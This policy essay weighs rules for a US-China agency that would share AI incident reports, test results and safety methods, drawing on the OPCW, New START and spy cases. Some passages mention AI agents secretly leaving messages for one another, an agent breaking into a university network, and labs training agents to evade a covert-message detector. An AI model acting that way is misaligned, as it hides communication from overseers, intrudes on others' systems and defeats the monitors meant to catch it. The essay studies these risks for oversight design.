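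### Five rules for an AI agency

**Access classes.** An agency could adapt the OPCW's classes to the four levels of disclosure for incidents and test results.

| Class | Material | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Bare accident notices, pass-or-fail results | All member governments |
| Limited | Warning signs, and causes after repair | Named officials and laboratory safety staff |
| On site | Transcripts, elicitation code, unreleased models | Approved evaluators, at the developer's premises |

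These classes would mainly protect training material and attack methods, but they would also keep some information from engineers who could use it to prevent an accident. If developers chose the class themselves, they could hide an embarrassing failure by marking it "on site", so the agency would need the power to challenge the label. The OPCW forbids states from using confidentiality to conceal violations.

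Confidentiality classes depend on the people who handle the material. In 2018, the OPCW investigated an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that an inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected material, against his team leader's instructions. A second inspector kept discussing confidential details with staff after he left the OPCW. An assessment by the first inspector appeared on a website in May 2019, but the investigators could not establish who had sent it. Both men disagreed with the official findings on Douma, and their supporters regard them as whistle-blowers. The report is the OPCW's account of its own critics, but the USB drive is good evidence that classifying material doesn't stop an employee who thinks he is right to share it.

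An AI agency could require **item-for-item reciprocity**, with each side sharing one test result for each one it receives. Under New START, a former nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged flight data each year from an equal number of missile tests, up to five each. Such a rule would prevent a one-way flow of information, but each side could still choose its least revealing tests, as New START allowed.

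A one-for-one rule suits accidents badly because the two countries won't have equal numbers of them. If a laboratory could report an accident only in return for another report, a useful warning might be delayed for months. Both countries should instead have the same duty to report accidents, however many reports each makes. A country that reported none would eventually look suspicious. If Chinese laboratories had an average of four reportable accidents a year at random times, the chance of none would be about 37% in a given quarter but under 2% in a whole year.

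The agency could share more as members show that they comply, starting with accident notices, adding test results after six months and sharing methods only after that. A member that cheated early would get little of value. But the most useful safety methods would arrive last, perhaps after an accident they could have prevented. A member could also comply until it received the valuable material and then cheat.

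A country that complies with a deal can't be sure the other side will stay in it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran got sanctions relief after the IAEA verified its first steps. The United States left in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Beijing would probably remember this if Washington promised to share a method later.

**Staff rules.** An agency could ban its evaluators from working for an AI developer for a year after they leave. Chinese open models trail American ones by less than a year, so much of what an evaluator knew about a particular model would be out of date by then, though general know-how lasts longer. The ban would make it harder to hire good people, who could earn far more at a company, unless the agency paid them during the waiting period.

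The OPCW has a different rule, which normally limits professional staff to seven years. It acknowledged that the policy might limit its secretariat's work (OPCW, 2023) and later agreed to let former staff fill up to 20 posts, normally after three years away (OPCW, 2025). For an AI agency, such a limit could make leaks worse by regularly sending experienced evaluators back to the job market. A waiting period can't stop people from talking, and it would do little about an evaluator on loan from a state institute who still reports to his old boss.

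The agency could let either country stop sending material if it suspected a leak. This would limit further losses, but it could not undo what the rival had already learned. Countries might also be tempted to use suspension as a bargaining tool, especially when trade negotiators run the talks, so accident notices should continue even if other sharing stops. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep announcing long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

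### A year under one package

Suppose the United States and China agreed to share three kinds of information for a year. Each would report accidents that reached the other's networks. In June and December, each would say whether its best model, released or not, scored above a fixed threshold on a hacking test. In September, the United States would share a method for detecting agents that secretly leave messages for one another, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

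Suppose that in February an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese university's network. The next day, Washington sends a bare notice with the account name the agent used, and the university finds the same name in its records. Beijing can now be fairly confident in the American explanation, though a spy agency could have staged the break-in. In April, after the company has repaired the flaw, Washington sends a sanitised report of the cause. China has learned that the agent could break into a university's network, which it would have discovered anyway.

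Suppose both models are below the threshold in December, only the American model is above it the following June, and both are above it by the next December. The American model crossed the threshold in the first half of the year and the Chinese model in the second half, so the lag could be anything from a few days to almost 12 months. Government testers already publish more precise information about released Chinese models. With monthly results, each side could estimate the lag to within about a month.

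Reporting only twice a year creates a safety risk, because a model that became dangerous in July would go unreported until December. The two countries could remove much of this risk by also requiring a report before either releases a model above the threshold. China would still find it harder to check American results than the United States would to check Chinese ones, because the best American models are closed.

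The detection method is the hardest item to share. A Chinese laboratory could use it to stop an accident, or to train agents that avoid setting it off. The American developer could reduce this danger by sharing the general method but keeping its alarm settings and a second detector private. Publishing the method would avoid most problems with export licences. Both sides could check that the method worked by running it on the same open-weight model with planted messages and comparing how many each found.

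Grieco's formula shows why the order matters. The values below are invented.

| Item | Value to the US | Value to China | U for the US at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident notices | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Threshold results | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Detection method | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Whole package | 7 | 8 | 6 |

The United States would never share the method alone at k = 1, but it should accept the package, which is worthwhile at any k below 7. By September, though, it will already have the June result and might be tempted to withhold the method. China's best protection is the prospect of another year of exchange. By breaking its promise, the United States would avoid a loss of 2 units, but it would lose 5 units a year if China then stopped sending threshold results. This protection works only if both countries expect the exchange to continue, so an election or a trade dispute could undo it.

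Suppose a newspaper prints the limited version of the February report in October, and nobody knows who leaked it. The OPCW's investigators spent about seven months on the Douma leak without finding out who sent the document to the website, so a rule that required proof before suspension would be nearly useless. The two countries could instead pause limited reports for 60 days and keep sending notices. They could also word each government's copy slightly differently to help trace the next leak.

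### Planning for a successful spy

A sceptic would object that a determined intelligence service can get around all these rules. In April 2018, four military intelligence officers from Russia, which was and still is a member of the OPCW, parked a rented car next to the organisation's headquarters in The Hague. They had equipment in the boot for breaking into its wifi and an antenna under a jacket. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* describes how Dutch intelligence stopped them before they got in. The officers had also bought train tickets to Switzerland, and one of them had looked up a laboratory there that analyses samples for the OPCW.

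Americans have also used inspections to spy. In 1999, the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had for three years hidden agents and listening equipment in United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq, without telling the UN body in charge. China could reasonably worry that the US would use an AI agency's inspections the same way.

These cases make it hard to justify storing both countries' most valuable secrets in one agency. A single break-in could expose them all, and a secrecy agreement is little use against a spy whose own government protects him.

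The best reply is for each country to assume that its rival's intelligence service will read whatever the agency receives, and to send only what the rival could have without doing it serious harm. The February notice and a pass-or-fail result easily meet that standard. A detection method meets it if it still works reasonably well once attackers know about it. Unreleased model weights and the best elicitation code don't meet it, even if the agency promises to keep them in its most secure class.

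That reply meets the sceptic's objection, but the agency would have to give up some of its most useful work. The two countries could not jointly search an unreleased model for its most dangerous abilities, since the transcripts alone would be worth stealing. They would also have to keep the agency's computers off the laboratories' networks, because otherwise a spy could use the agency to reach secrets that nobody had agreed to share.
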